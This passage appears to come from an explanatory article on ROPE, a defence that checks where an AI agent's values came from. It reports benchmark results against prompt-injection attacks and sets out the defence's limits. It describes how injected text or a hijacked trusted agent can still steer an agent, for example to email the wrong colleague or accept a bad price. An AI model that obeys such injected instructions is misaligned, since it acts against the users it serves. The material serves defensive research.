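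where $x_p$ is the value the agent wants to use and $A_p(t)$ is the set of values that approved sources have supplied by time $t$.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a document and email the result to Lily. Depending on the rule, the address must appear in the request, in a message the email system has verified as Lily's, or in the user's own records. If another agent's message contains a different address, ROPE blocks the agent from sending the summary there. Rewording the message can't change this, because the check doesn't depend on how persuasive untrusted text is.

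On AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks, an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of ordinary tasks, and 49.6% of attacks on it succeeded. With the ROPE defence, it completed 36.7%, and only 0.3% of attacks succeeded. It completed 18.3% with DRIFT and none with CaMeL. In AutoDojo's tests on easier tasks, both CaMeL and ROPE gave strong protection, but CaMeL usually reduced the agents' performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. Some researchers worked on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent attack on ROPE would be valuable.

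ROPE's guarantee is narrower than its results suggest. It covers where a value came from, not whether the agent should use it. If a user names two colleagues, an injection might still get the agent to send a file to the wrong one. ROPE also doesn't restrict some details, such as the wording of an email the agent writes, and it can reject a correct value that the agent calculated. It blocks payment to an account number that appears only in an unsigned file, even if the user asked the agent to pay the bill in that file.

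Trusted agents are a harder problem because ROPE assumes that a message from a verified account reflects the wishes of the account's owner. That assumption failed in the Google case, where a trusted account posted a stranger's words. If a user names a colleague's agent as a source and someone hijacks that agent, its messages will still pass the check.

Competing agents also need information from each other. A buyer has to take the price from the seller's message, so a rule that excluded everything the seller wrote would make the deal impossible. If the rule accepted the seller's text, an injected command could make the buyer agree to a terrible price. A spending limit enforced by ordinary code would cap the buyer's loss whether the seller had injected a command, lied or bargained well.
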